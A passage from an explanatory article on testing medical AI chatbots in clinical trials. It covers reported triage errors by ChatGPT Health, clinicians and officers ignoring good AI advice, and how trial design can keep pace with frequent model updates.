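The new model may still not help people, however. Newer products can fail even in tests without users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. OpenAI claims that its models ask more follow-up questions, which is relevant because missing facts caused many of the errors in the Oxford trial. Another trial is needed to show whether people now make better decisions.

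Some findings are also about the users, and these may still hold when the models tested are out of date. The officers in Kenya ignored good advice from GPT-4o, and the American doctors left out good advice from the much newer GPT-5.4. The two groups, tasks and measures differ, so this doesn't prove that the problem is unchanged with better models, but it is risky to assume that it has gone away.

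Researchers can study how a model talks to people separately from its medical knowledge. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in Google's health app in which patients prepare for an appointment by chatting with an AI agent. The three groups use the same interface and differ only in the agent's instructions. Findings about which instructions work could carry over to the next model. But every group has an agent, so the trial cannot show whether patients would do just as well without one.

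Researchers could also report trial results sooner. Penda enrolled its patients in twelve weeks and followed each for two weeks, so most of the delay came from analysis, writing and peer review. A clinic chain could publish interim results, or keep a permanent comparison group and move the other group to a new model on fixed dates.

If researchers lock the model version, as McKinney and colleagues recommend, the result is soon out of date. With a permanent comparison group, each version could stay locked for a few months. But if each version needed more than 10,800 patients in each group to detect a fall in treatment failures, few clinics could finish before the next update. Most would have to pool results from several versions to measure treatment failures, and judge each new version on a more frequent outcome, such as how often staff follow its good advice and reject its bad advice.
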